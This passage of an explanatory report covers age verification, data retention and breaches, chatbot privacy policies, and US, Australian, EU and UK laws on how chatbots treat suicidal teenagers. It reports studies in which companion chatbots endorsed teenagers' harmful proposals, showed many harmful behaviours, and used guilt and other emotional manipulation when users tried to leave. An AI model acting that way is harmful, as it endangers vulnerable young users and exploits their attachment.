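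Persona's customers decide how long the company keeps data, so the seven-day limit depends on its arrangement with OpenAI. In *An independent code review of Persona’s data practices*, Persona's chief executive, Song (2026), writes that the company's software allows biometric data to be kept for up to three years, but that Persona advises customers to delete data immediately unless regulations require them to keep it.

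Song's figures come from a review by Trail of Bits, a security firm that Persona hired. Its researchers spent three engineering weeks on the source code and found nothing that contradicted Persona's claims, including the claim that police have no back door. They had no access to customers' data, and Song acknowledges that a company determined to hide something could keep it out of the code. The review is decent evidence that the three-year limit exists, but it cannot confirm that Persona deleted a particular ChatGPT user's selfie by the seventh day.

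The review followed a discovery by outside researchers in February 2026. They found 2,456 files of Persona's website code on a publicly accessible test site, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026). The files described 269 possible checks, many of them unrelated to age, such as comparing people with watchlists. Persona replied that no customer uses all 269 and that the site held no personal data.

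Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, wrote in *Post-incident review* that browsers already download the same code in a less readable form. He blamed an unclear internal policy. Persona took the site down 24 minutes after its security team heard about it. By his account, the incident revealed what Persona's software can do but did not expose anyone's documents.

One of the researchers, vmfunc (2026), complained that Song's first reply did not mention a web address containing OpenAI's name and the word "watchlistdb". The name alone doesn't show that Persona screens people who only want to prove their age, and OpenAI's help page describes no such check. Trail of Bits later found that Persona's watchlist tool compares details such as names and birth dates with public sources, and found no processing of faces. OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing every check that ChatGPT's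 age verification runs.

Character.AI also uses Persona. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), a user who disputes the company's age estimate can take a selfie, and Persona asks for a document only if the selfie check fails. Character.AI says it never sees the documents. The only retention period found for Character.AI, one week, comes from a marketing blog (RoboRhythms' *Character AI age assurance pop up appears*), so it needs confirmation.

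Meta has used the British company Yoti to estimate Instagram users' ages from selfies. Yoti claims in *Helping Instagram to create safer online experiences with new Teen Accounts* that it deletes each selfie as soon as it delivers the estimate. If so, this is safer than keeping the image for a week.

### Identity documents have already leaked

In October 2025 Discord, a group chat platform, announced that an attacker had broken into 5CA, a customer service contractor. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) estimates that the breach may have exposed the identity photos of about 70,000 users. The attacker may also have obtained names, email addresses, the last four digits of payment cards and messages to support staff. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million identity photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs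 Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Discord told The Record that the hackers' numbers were wrong and part of an extortion attempt.

The contractor held the photos because it reviewed appeals about age, and the people most likely to appeal are adults mistaken for teenagers. Persona's deletion rule would not cover, for example, a passport photo that a ChatGPT user emailed to customer support.

A much larger leak came to light on 1 September 2026. KrebsOnSecurity's *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses* (2026) reported that a criminal service was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences, and that the evidence pointed to IDScan.net, an identity-checking company in Louisiana. The company confirmed the breach three days later in an online notice. Smalley's *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (2026) reported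 that the notice did not give the number of people affected and included an instruction that kept it out of search engines.

The IDScan.net scans appear to come from physical counters, such as car rental desks and cannabis shops. The company was not checking the ages of chatbot users, but the case shows the risk of keeping ID scans. KrebsOnSecurity's *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (2026) found that IDScan.net kept every record by default and that customers on the cheapest plan could not change this. The company dates the intrusion from 4 April to 2 September 2026, yet Brian Krebs, who runs KrebsOnSecurity, found his own licence for sale with a scan date of June 2025. Either the company had kept his scan for at least nine months or the thieves had got in earlier, as they claim.

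Deleting documents after a week limits some thefts much more than others. Suppose 100,000 people a week verify their age with a company. A thief who copies everything in one day gets document images for about 100,000 people if the company deletes them after seven days, and for 15.6 million if it deletes them after three years. An intruder who stays for 151 days, as one did at IDScan.net, gets images for about 2.3 million people even under the seven-day rule, because new documents keep arriving.

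Members of both houses of Congress have since asked five identity-checking companies, including Persona, how they secure, keep and share data. Craig Keefner, an industry analyst, told KrebsOnSecurity that lawmakers have focused much more on requiring checks than on requiring deletion of the data.

Critics see these leaks as confirming an older warning, and Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026) argues that age verification always ends up as identity verification. Biometric Update's *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* gives the industry's reply that the stolen scans came from plastic cards handed to clerks, and that estimating age from a face requires no document. This reply is fair about the source of the leak but less convincing for people close to 18, because a selfie often can't establish their age and the company then asks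 for a document.

### Proving only that someone is over 18

Someone can prove they are an adult without revealing who they are. An authority that already knows their date of birth, such as a licensing office, puts a digitally signed credential on their phone. When a service such as ChatGPT checks whether the user is over 18, the phone sends back "yes" with a mathematical proof that the authority's signature supports the answer. The service verifies the proof with the authority's public key and doesn't receive the user's name or date of birth. In the most private version, a zero-knowledge proof, the phone doesn't reveal the signature either, so two services cannot compare signatures to tell that they share a user.

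This would remove the stored documents that thieves want, but it leaves other problems. A teenager can borrow an older brother's phone. Adults without a suitable document or phone cannot get the credential. The proof also goes to an account that may already hold the user's name, payment details and years of conversations, so the user is no more anonymous than before.

Someone without a credential isn't necessarily a minor, so OpenAI would have to either keep predicting ages for everyone without one or put them all in the teen version. The second option would end the profiling, but adults who can't or won't get a credential would be limited to the teen version.

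Another design keeps the selfie on the user's device. Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ* describes a video selfie that the phone analyses and never stores, with only an age group sent to Discord. Because the video never reaches Discord's servers, a breach there could not expose it. But estimating age on the device is no more accurate near 18 than doing so on a server, and users have more opportunity to tamper with the result because they control the device.

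The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI, 2026) concluded in a technical assessment that no single age-check method is enough and that many of the most private ones are not widely available. It recommends letting users choose a more private method if they have one, instead of making everyone try the methods in a fixed order, as Character.AI does with a selfie and then a document. For ChatGPT, OpenAI could offer the credential as an alternative to Persona, which would help adults who have one while letting the others continue to use Persona.

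### Is a conversation with ChatGPT like one with a doctor?

OpenAI scans what users write, however they prove their age. Its privacy policies allow it to monitor any content on its services to prevent misuse. This includes Temporary Chats, which stay out of the user's history and out of training. OpenAI normally deletes these chats within 30 days but may keep them longer for safety or legal reasons. Neither policy specifies how long OpenAI keeps flags or reviewers' notes.

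Human review intrudes most on privacy, and it often affects people in no evident danger. In the earlier example of one million linked teenagers, almost four in five of those the detector flagged had shown no explicit signs of suicidal intent, yet a stranger would read what they wrote. Parents see much less. In a 2025 document on user safety, OpenAI promises to share only the information that parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager.

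A teenager can stop the alerts by unlinking the account but cannot refuse the scanning. For users in Europe, OpenAI justifies the alerts as necessary to protect someone's "vital interests", a legal ground that does not depend on consent. That ground is reasonable when a life may be at risk, but it is weaker for monitoring teenagers who have no linked account, because no parent can get an alert about them.

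Altman wrote that OpenAI was pressing policymakers to give conversations with AI the same level of protection as conversations with doctors and lawyers. His exceptions for the gravest risks don't in themselves contradict that principle, since doctors also break confidentiality to prevent a death.

But OpenAI's current policies let it do much more with personal data than a doctor could. The company may share the data with authorities or other third parties to protect its own property, to guard against legal liability, or if it decides in its "sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. It may also use past chats to choose the ads that some adults see, subject to their settings and, in Europe, their consent. The legal protection Altman wants is still only a proposal. A 17-year-old who tells a therapist about suicidal thoughts generally has some legal protection against a court demanding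 the notes, while OpenAI may have to hand over the same words from ChatGPT if it receives a valid subpoena.

Altman also promised security features that would keep data private "even from OpenAI employees". Such features would conflict with human review unless the system opened only the conversations that the detector had flagged. That would improve privacy for users who were not flagged, but a false flag would still let reviewers read a conversation that its writer believed nobody could read.

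OpenAI could bring its practice closer to Altman's comparison without waiting for a new law. It could set a deletion date for flags and reviewers' notes and commit to using them only for safety. It could also tell adults afterwards when a reviewer has read their conversation. Telling a teenager is harder if the reviewer decided against alerting a parent, because the teenager may then stop confiding in the chatbot.

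## Which parts of the policy does the law require?

No law in force in December 2026 appears to require a chatbot company to alert a parent when a teenager writes about suicide. The most common legal duty, which covers adults as well as teenagers, is to have a procedure for referring suicidal users to a crisis service. California has passed a stronger law, named after Adam Raine, but its rules on parental alerts start only in July 2027 and allow a company to offer a direct line to a helpline instead.

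The table compares California's two laws with the GUARD Act, a bill in Congress.

| What the rule demands | SB 243, in force since January 2026 | SB 1119, mostly from July 2027 | GUARD Act, a federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A self-harm protocol for every user | Yes | Keeps SB 243's rule | None reported |
| Special treatment of minors | Yes, if the company knows the user is a minor, but not on self-harm | Yes, including a crisis protocol and time limits | Penalties if a chatbot pushes them towards self-harm |
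| Age checks | No | Yes, unless the company protects every user as a child | Yes, for companion chatbots |
| Parental tools or alerts | No | Parental controls; an alert is one of two options in an emergency | None reported |
| A ban on minors' use | No | No | Yes, for companion chatbots |

### California's first law barely mentions age and self-harm together

SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. Gluck (2026) describes it in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* as the first comprehensive state effort to regulate companion chatbots for minors. The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). Character.AI clearly meets this definition. ChatGPT probably does too, because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, and the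 exemption for productivity tools covers only bots used solely for that purpose.

Three duties apply whatever the user's age. A company must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would take it for a human, and it must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. It must not run the chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The company must publish this protocol and, under it, refer users who express such thoughts to a hotline or text line.

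Three more duties apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor. It must tell the minor that the chatbot is AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. None of these duties concerns self-harm. A company can therefore comply with SB 243 while giving a suicidal 15-year-old the same reply as a suicidal 50-year-old. This means that in California, the separate teen and adult policies of 2026 are largely the companies' own choice.

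From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and California's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the figures. Legislators dropped a more useful requirement that companies count how often minors expressed suicidal thoughts and how often an attempt or death followed. Some safety advocates withdrew their support over this and other changes, according to Built In. The referral count won't separate teenagers from adults. It will also rise if more users are in distress or if the software becomes quicker to offer a hotline.

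Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, as well as legal fees and a court order.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have kept AI companions from children unless the companions were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. Newsom supported the aim but feared the bill might unintentionally amount to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors".

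His reading is plausible. All the chatbots in the large simulated-teenager study sometimes failed, and a developer who knows this can hardly call the next failure unforeseeable. A supporter of the bill could answer that children should not be offered a product that cannot meet the standard. Newsom weighed this argument against the value of teenagers learning to use AI safely, which his veto message also stressed.

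Industry groups had asked for the veto. CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025) objected to vague definitions and "unreasonable knowledge standards". Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that Newsom promised to develop another bill the following year, building on SB 243.

### Adam's Law makes the alert optional

The successor was SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. OpenAI and Pinterest publicly supported it that day, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). In the California State Senate press release *A Victory for Children*, the bill's authors said it requires notifying a parent when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm.

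The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a company to do at least one of two things when it determines that there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. It must either notify a parent whose account is linked and tell the child it is doing so, provided the notice does not risk serious harm to the child, or give the child a direct connection to the 988 crisis line or an equivalent. A company that always offers the connection never has to alert a parent before an injury. If a teenager has no linked parent account, the connection is the only option.

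A company has a firmer duty if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on" conversations with its chatbot. It must then notify a parent, if practicable, and keep the relevant records for at least three years. This would help the family find out what happened, but it would not prevent the harm.

The alert option addresses two problems with current practice. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention warning a teenager before sending an alert, so if the company relied on alerts to comply, it would have to add a warning. The exception for a risk of serious harm also gives reviewers a legal reason not to alert a parent when the danger is at home. Separately, companies will have to tell teenagers with linked accounts in advance that they may contact a parent.

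The law's time limits could also prevent a good reply. By default, children will get at most one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent with a linked account can change this. The law makes no exception for a teenager in crisis. Under OpenAI's own rules, ChatGPT should never quit a conversation with a suicidal user, but a teenager who starts to disclose something after 55 minutes may reach the session limit. The company could then direct the teenager to a helpline, though one who has never told anyone may not call.

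The law also requires the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations to be off by default, with some leeway for users aged 16 and over. It exempts information needed for the child's safety, so software could still track warning signs that build up over weeks.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue when a failure in the crisis protocol causes actual harm, but the law gives them no right to sue over the later duty to notify.

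National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* says SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its requirements start on 1 July. The law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, and nothing in the text delays the deletion. On a plain reading, California therefore seems set to have neither those duties nor most of the new requirements for half a year. The crisis referral for every user stays in force throughout.

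### The reward for not knowing

A duty that depends on knowing a user's age can give a company a reason not to find out. Suppose a company has one million users under 18 in California and half of them give their real age. If it asks nothing more, it knows of 500,000 minors. If it adds a prediction model that identifies 88% of the rest, it may know of 940,000 and so owe all of them SB 243's extra duties. SB 243 does not define knowledge, so it is unclear whether an 80% probability that someone is 16 would count.

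In practice, a company gains little by not finding out users' ages, since break reminders are easy to provide. OpenAI introduced age prediction in the same month that SB 243 took effect. Lawsuits also give companies a reason to check, because a company that chose not to may have to explain that choice to a jury.

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes different approaches in other states. Some laws require an age check first, some apply when a company knows or should reasonably believe that a user is a minor, and some protect every user. A "should reasonably believe" rule makes it harder for a company to ignore a user who keeps mentioning tenth grade. But a cautious company will then want to analyse everyone's conversations for such clues, and privacy advocates object to this profiling.

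From January 2027, SB 1119 requires a company to either determine users' ages or apply the child protections to everyone, although most of those protections don't start until July. A company that picks the second option may lift the default time limits only for users it actually knows are adults. Adults who want to chat for more than two hours a day would still have to prove their age, so this option reduces data collection but doesn't end it.

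California is relying on another of its laws, the Digital Age Assurance Act, to help companies determine users' ages. The operating system or app store sends the app an age bracket, such as 16 to 17. Under the Act as passed in 2025, a developer that receives the bracket counts as knowing the user's age range, so the chatbot company doesn't need a selfie or passport. But the bracket is based on the age someone entered when setting up the device, so it is still self-declared.

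From July 2027, companies that exclude minors must also publish a description of how they check ages, which addresses part of Megan Garcia's complaint about Character.AI's methods.

OpenAI had been asking lawmakers for similar rules. Its Teen Safety Blueprint, published in November 2025, proposed age estimation, teen protections whenever a user's age is in doubt, and parental controls. In January 2026, OpenAI joined Common Sense Media in proposing a California ballot measure on children's use of AI. OpenAI was already building most of what it proposed, so complying with such rules would cost it less than it would cost a smaller competitor. This advantage is a reason to check the details of the rules, though not a reason to reject them.

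### Bills that would keep minors out

The GUARD Act would bar everyone under 18 from companion chatbots, so those chatbots would not need a separate teen policy. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Companies whose chatbots push children towards self-harm would face criminal fines of up to $250,000 per offence.

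An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to freeze every existing chatbot account until the user's age was verified, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*. The committee amended it so that only companion chatbots need verification, and companies can use information that a bank, app store or operating system already holds. Senator Alex Padilla voted for the bill but had concerns about data security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the bill's definitions remain unclear, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*. The definitions matter for ChatGPT because OpenAI does not market it as a companion, but many teenagers use it as one.

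The bill does not appear to have become law. In late August, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) recorded that the House had passed a different bill on children and chatbots, the KIDS Act, and that Senate committees had approved two others. One of these, by Senator Ted Cruz, relies on parent-managed family accounts.

New York's legislature has also passed a bill that would keep minors away from companion chatbots, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The bill still needed the governor's signature, and Gluck and Fryc did not list it as signed in late August, so the headline of Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) is premature.

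The state laws that did pass are milder. By June 2026, at least eleven states had companion chatbot laws, according to MultiState, and all require a protocol for referring suicidal users to crisis services. Georgia and Washington require the protocol to cover eating disorders too. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that New York's existing law has required crisis referrals since 5 November 2025. Washington's and Oregon's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

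Most of these laws exempt virtual assistants and other systems whose main purpose is not companionship. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Meta AI may therefore be legally required to refer a suicidal user to a crisis line in one state but not in another.

### Australia, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Australian law goes further than any American law now in force in linking age checks to self-harm. In September 2025, the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered industry codes that cover AI companions. The codes took effect in March 2026. Companies must keep minors from sexual content and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and must check users' ages if a chatbot can produce it. These duties apply whether or not a parent knows about the conversation. Breaches can cost up to A$49.5 million.

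The European Union has no specific rule on how a chatbot should answer a suicidal teenager. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm, but that ban would be hard to apply to a chatbot that merely misses a warning sign. Data protection law has had more effect so far. In 2025, Italy's privacy regulator fined the maker of Replika, a companion app, €5 million, partly because the app had no working age check. That November, the European Parliament voted for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with parental consent, but the vote was not binding.

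In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act requires services that allow content encouraging suicide or self-harm to use highly effective age checks to keep children from seeing it. The Act was written for search engines and platforms where users share content with each other, so a chatbot that talks privately with one person can fall outside it. In February 2026, the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so the extension would cover replies that encourage it, but not a failure to alert a parent.

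### Regulators use older laws

American regulators have already used existing powers to examine chatbots. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, about how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots' possible harms, according to *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots*, an opinion article in The Western Journal. The FTC used its power to study an industry, which does not require it to accuse anyone of breaking the law. No findings from the study have come to light.

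On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the first state suit against OpenAI, alleging deceptive practices, negligence and product liability violations. The state objects that OpenAI does not require children to link their accounts to a parent's, notifies parents only in "limited situations", and never lets them see what their child wrote (Gold, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it's unsafe for children*). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for minors into its products, including age prediction and parental tools. Florida is seeking $10,000 per violation (AFP, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI, CEO Altman over ChatGPT 'endangering kids, deceiving parents'*).

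AFP also quotes the state's claim that free ChatGPT has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever". That claim is too strong, because OpenAI had begun rolling out age prediction five months earlier, though Florida could argue that prediction doesn't count as verification. The demand for access to children's chats would go well beyond Adam's Law, and the evidence on confidentiality suggests that such access would make some teenagers disclose less.

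On 28 September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). It would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors at all, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. If the court granted it, Florida would have something close to the ban that Newsom had feared in AB 1064. No ruling on the request has come to light.

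### Free speech

No court appears to have decided whether a companion chatbot law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The closest ruling came in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit proceed and declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties settled before any court ruled further on the question.

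A month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages. Supporters of age checks for chatbots can cite that decision, but it rested on the states' long-recognised power to keep sexual material from minors, and there is no such history for conversations about suicide. In 2011 the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, because children have free-speech rights too and the state cannot simply add new categories of forbidden material. A law requiring hotline referrals restricts very little speech and should be fairly safe from challenge. A law that barred 17-year-olds from chatbots, or made adults show ID before discussing suicide, would be much easier to challenge.

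## Do restrictions push teenagers to less safe tools?

When Character.AI stopped teenagers from chatting with its characters in November 2025, some teenagers asked on Reddit for alternatives, and developers of small companion sites suggested their own. So restrictions do move some teenagers to services that may be less safe, but there is no public data on how many. The harm depends partly on which service they leave. A teenager who leaves ChatGPT for a companion app will probably get worse replies in a crisis, but one who leaves Character.AI may not, because Character.AI did badly in safety tests.

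### How Character.AI ended teenagers' chats

Character.AI gave users under 18 about four weeks' notice that it would end open-ended chat for them by 25 November, according to Nolan's (2025) *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, published on 29 October. Until then, the company would limit them to two hours of chat a day and lower the limit over the following weeks. It planned to replace open-ended chat with tools for making videos, stories and streams with the characters. It also gave teenagers lists of other online forums and of mental health resources, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*.

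The first limit probably changed little for a typical user. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the platform, cites a co-founder's figure of about two hours a day for the average user across all ages. The limit most affected the heaviest users, who were probably also the most attached. Some of these "power users" got a few more weeks of hour-long chats with characters they already knew, according to Sherwood News.

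The new tools may suit a teenager who used the platform to invent stories, though Child Magazines' *How do teens really use AI companions?* argues that the ban also ended a lot of playful and creative use. The tools do much less for a teenager who used to tell a character about suicidal thoughts, because they don't offer a conversation.

### The warning about sudden loss

Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the ban. But before it took full effect, she warned that losing a companion too quickly could leave some teenagers at risk of self-harm or suicide. She told KQED that they might feel as if "their best friend just died", and she asked California's public health department to tell parents to watch their children closely in the following weeks. The department did not tell KQED whether it would.

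Others who wanted stricter rules for Character.AI had similar concerns. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for families suing the company, called the ban a good first step but said the company had not addressed the effect of suddenly cutting off users who had become dependent. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media thought the time limits were better than an immediate stop, but he wanted a slower reduction and more done to help distressed teenagers reach a clinician.

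The best evidence on this question comes from Reddit. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 cases in which a company changed, restricted or shut down an AI companion, including Character.AI's limits on minors. For 19 of the cases, they analysed about 7.1 million posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used software to classify the language and compared the results with three unaffected Reddit communities to adjust for wider trends.

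After an average change, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. If 2% of posts did so before, about 2.2% would afterwards. The 95% interval runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise, so the average effect is uncertain. The evidence that the type of change matters is stronger. When a company removed or severely restricted something users relied on to keep the relationship going, the rise in the odds was about 46% greater than after milder changes, with an interval from 10% to 91%.

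Loneliness also increased more when the company gave users no practical help with the change, such as a way to export their conversations. This supports Halpern's concern about how a company shuts down a companion, but it doesn't show that the company should keep the companion running.

The study has no separate estimate for Character.AI's ban, and it did not find that changes affecting minors or other vulnerable users had a larger effect. With only 19 cases, it could easily have missed such a difference. Do and colleagues also selected most cases partly because users had complained, which may exaggerate the average reaction. The study measured suicidal language on a forum rather than suicide attempts.

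Teenagers' accounts are mixed. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that software had judged likely to come from teenagers. One user wrote that the app had helped their mental health but that they could no longer use it because they were a minor. Others accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing emotional support and creative writing. Another described having a panic attack after waking to find the site unavailable. A sudden ban could be painful for such a user, though a parent might see the same reaction as a reason to end the dependence.

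### Where did Character.AI's teenagers go?

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of displacement. Its reporters found Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives, and interviewed four developers of small chatbot platforms. One, in Canada, said he was trying to profit from people leaving Character.AI and that his core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old. Another, in London, said he gained his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. His platform later reached 100,000 users.

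Those are the developers' own figures, and they don't separate teenagers from adults. The investigation also doesn't date the London developer's first recruits, so some may have arrived before the ban. Even if all 100,000 had come from Character.AI, they would equal 0.5% of its roughly 20 million monthly users. But there are dozens of such platforms, and some banned users went to larger uncensored ones. The interviews show that teenagers had other platforms available and that developers were recruiting them, but they don't show how many teenagers moved.

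Reddit users also helped each other move to other platforms. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of roleplay with chatbots, has a category for posts about leaving Character.AI, which includes mentions of other platforms and of migration tools that users had built. Such tools make a move more likely because users leave less behind.

Many of the platforms that the Bureau reviewed checked age only by asking users to tick a box. Some developers read users' private conversations, including one whose site claimed to encrypt them. According to a presentation by Robb for Common Sense Media, about a quarter of 758 teenagers who used AI companions had shared personal information with one. A teenager who moves to a small site can therefore lose privacy even if its replies are no worse.

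Some minors probably stayed on Character.AI after the ban. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes the platform's age limits as weakly enforced because users could sign up with a false age, but this criticism may not apply to the age model introduced with the ban.

### Meta's pause is a milder test

Meta announced on 23 January 2026 that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide in the coming weeks. Mosseri and Wang explained that the company wanted its planned parental controls to apply to a new version it was building. Teenagers could already use only a limited group of characters, on subjects such as education, sport and hobbies. According to Diallo (2026), in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, the new characters would stick to the same subjects.

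The characters do not appear to have come back. In April, The American Bazaar (2026) described the pause without reporting a return, and in mid-July Meta's own post still gave no return date. There is no known later announcement of a return.

Meta kept its general assistant available to teenagers, which should make them less likely to move to other tools. A teenager who wants to talk about a bad day can still do so in the same app, under Meta's teen rules. The app no longer offers teenagers a particular fictional boyfriend, but Meta had already meant to exclude romantic characters for them. There is no known study of what these teenagers did next either, so it is only a reasonable guess that fewer of them left than at Character.AI.

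### How many teenagers use chatbots for support?

Surveys agree that most American teenagers have tried chatbots, but they measure use differently. Common Sense Media's polling found that nearly three in four had tried one and about half used one regularly, according to KQED. A third said they preferred talking to a chatbot to talking to a person. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey in which just over 60% of American adolescents had used conversational chatbots. Child Magazines reports that three in ten US teenagers used AI daily in 2026.

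Emotional support is a narrower use. In the national survey mentioned earlier, which is the closest measure, nearly one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 sought mental health advice from chatbots. That age range includes young adults, and the question may miss teenagers who want comfort or company but don't ask for advice. Even so, restricting these conversations would probably affect millions of young people, most of them not in a crisis.

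### Are the alternatives worse in a crisis?

Companion apps do much worse than general assistants in tests with simulated teenagers. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* tested 15 companion apps and 10 general assistants in 2025, before Character.AI's ban. A researcher played teenagers in three situations: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

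| Result | Companion apps | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate response | 22% | 83% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed further care | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |
| Had a published policy on self-harm content | 47% | 100% |

The first three rows combine all three situations, but the paediatricians' ratings were similar for each situation. Clark found a difference in the same direction in a much smaller test. Two companion bots endorsed 58% of fictional teenagers' harmful proposals, while eight therapy bots endorsed 25%.

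Liao and colleagues (2026) scored every product on the same scale, so their results can be used to compare the risks of switching between them. Five or more harmful behaviours appeared in 77% of conversations with Replika, a popular companion app, compared with 17% for GPT-5.5 and at least 85% for each of the three Character.AI personas. On this measure, a teenager who leaves ChatGPT for Replika moves to a far more dangerous product. Leaving Character.AI for Replika is slightly safer, and leaving it for ChatGPT is much safer. Switching from a companion app to a general assistant doesn't always help, though, since Grok 4.3 did about as badly as the companion apps.

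When teenage characters had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the companion apps averaged 10.6 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 4.2 for the general assistants. The companion apps often responded warmly but rarely referred the user to crisis help. A teenager could therefore find a companion app more comforting than ChatGPT but get less protection from it.

Neither study covers the small sites that recruited Character.AI's users. The paediatric study chose the most visited chatbots and excluded those with pornographic content, while Liao and colleagues tested only two companion products. The Bureau found characters built around self-harm on some platforms, and the London developer let users connect models that had no safety training. These sites are probably less safe than Replika, but nobody appears to have measured the difference.

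Companion apps can also be hard to leave. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School analysed 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps, including Character.AI, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism. In 37% of cases, the chatbot responded with some form of emotional manipulation, such as guilt. A teenager who moves to another companion app may therefore stay longer than they intended. But the finding is also an argument for Character.AI's ban, which ended the chat for teenagers who had struggled to stop.

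### What age checks on pornography sites suggest

Age checks on pornography sites offer a rough comparison. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) compared Google searches in US states that required such checks with a weighted combination of states that did not. Searches fell by about 51% for the largest site that complied and rose by about 48% for the largest site that didn't. Searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by about 24%.

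The first two percentages are based on different starting totals, so they do not mean that almost everyone switched. For example, if the compliant site had 100 searches before the law and the other had 50, the first would lose 51 and the second would gain 24, less than half of the number lost. Search totals also don't show how many people visited either site or how often.

The study supports the general idea that many users look for a service without the restriction when one is easy to find, but its numbers do not transfer to chatbots. Most people searching for pornography are probably adults, some of whom don't want to show an identity document. A VPN can get around a state law by hiding a user's location, but that does little against a ban that a company applies everywhere, as Character.AI and Meta did. Pornography sites are also easy to substitute for one another, whereas a teenager may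 feel that no other chatbot can replace a character they have talked to for months. That attachment could keep some teenagers from moving and lead others to rebuild the same character elsewhere.

OpenAI's policy differs even more from these age checks, because a suicidal teenager can still talk to ChatGPT. That teenager has less reason to go elsewhere than someone blocked from a site, unless a refusal or the possibility of a parental alert puts them off.

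### When would displacement cancel the benefit?

A calculation gives the share of teenagers who can move to other tools before a policy stops reducing total harm. Let *h0* be the average harm per teenager before the policy, *h1* the average harm to those who stay under it, and *h2* the average harm to those who move to an alternative. If a share *s* moves, the average harm afterwards is (1 − *s*) × *h1* + *s* × *h2*. If *h1* is below *h2*, the policy reduces total harm when *s* is below (*h0* − *h1*)/(*h2* − *h1*).

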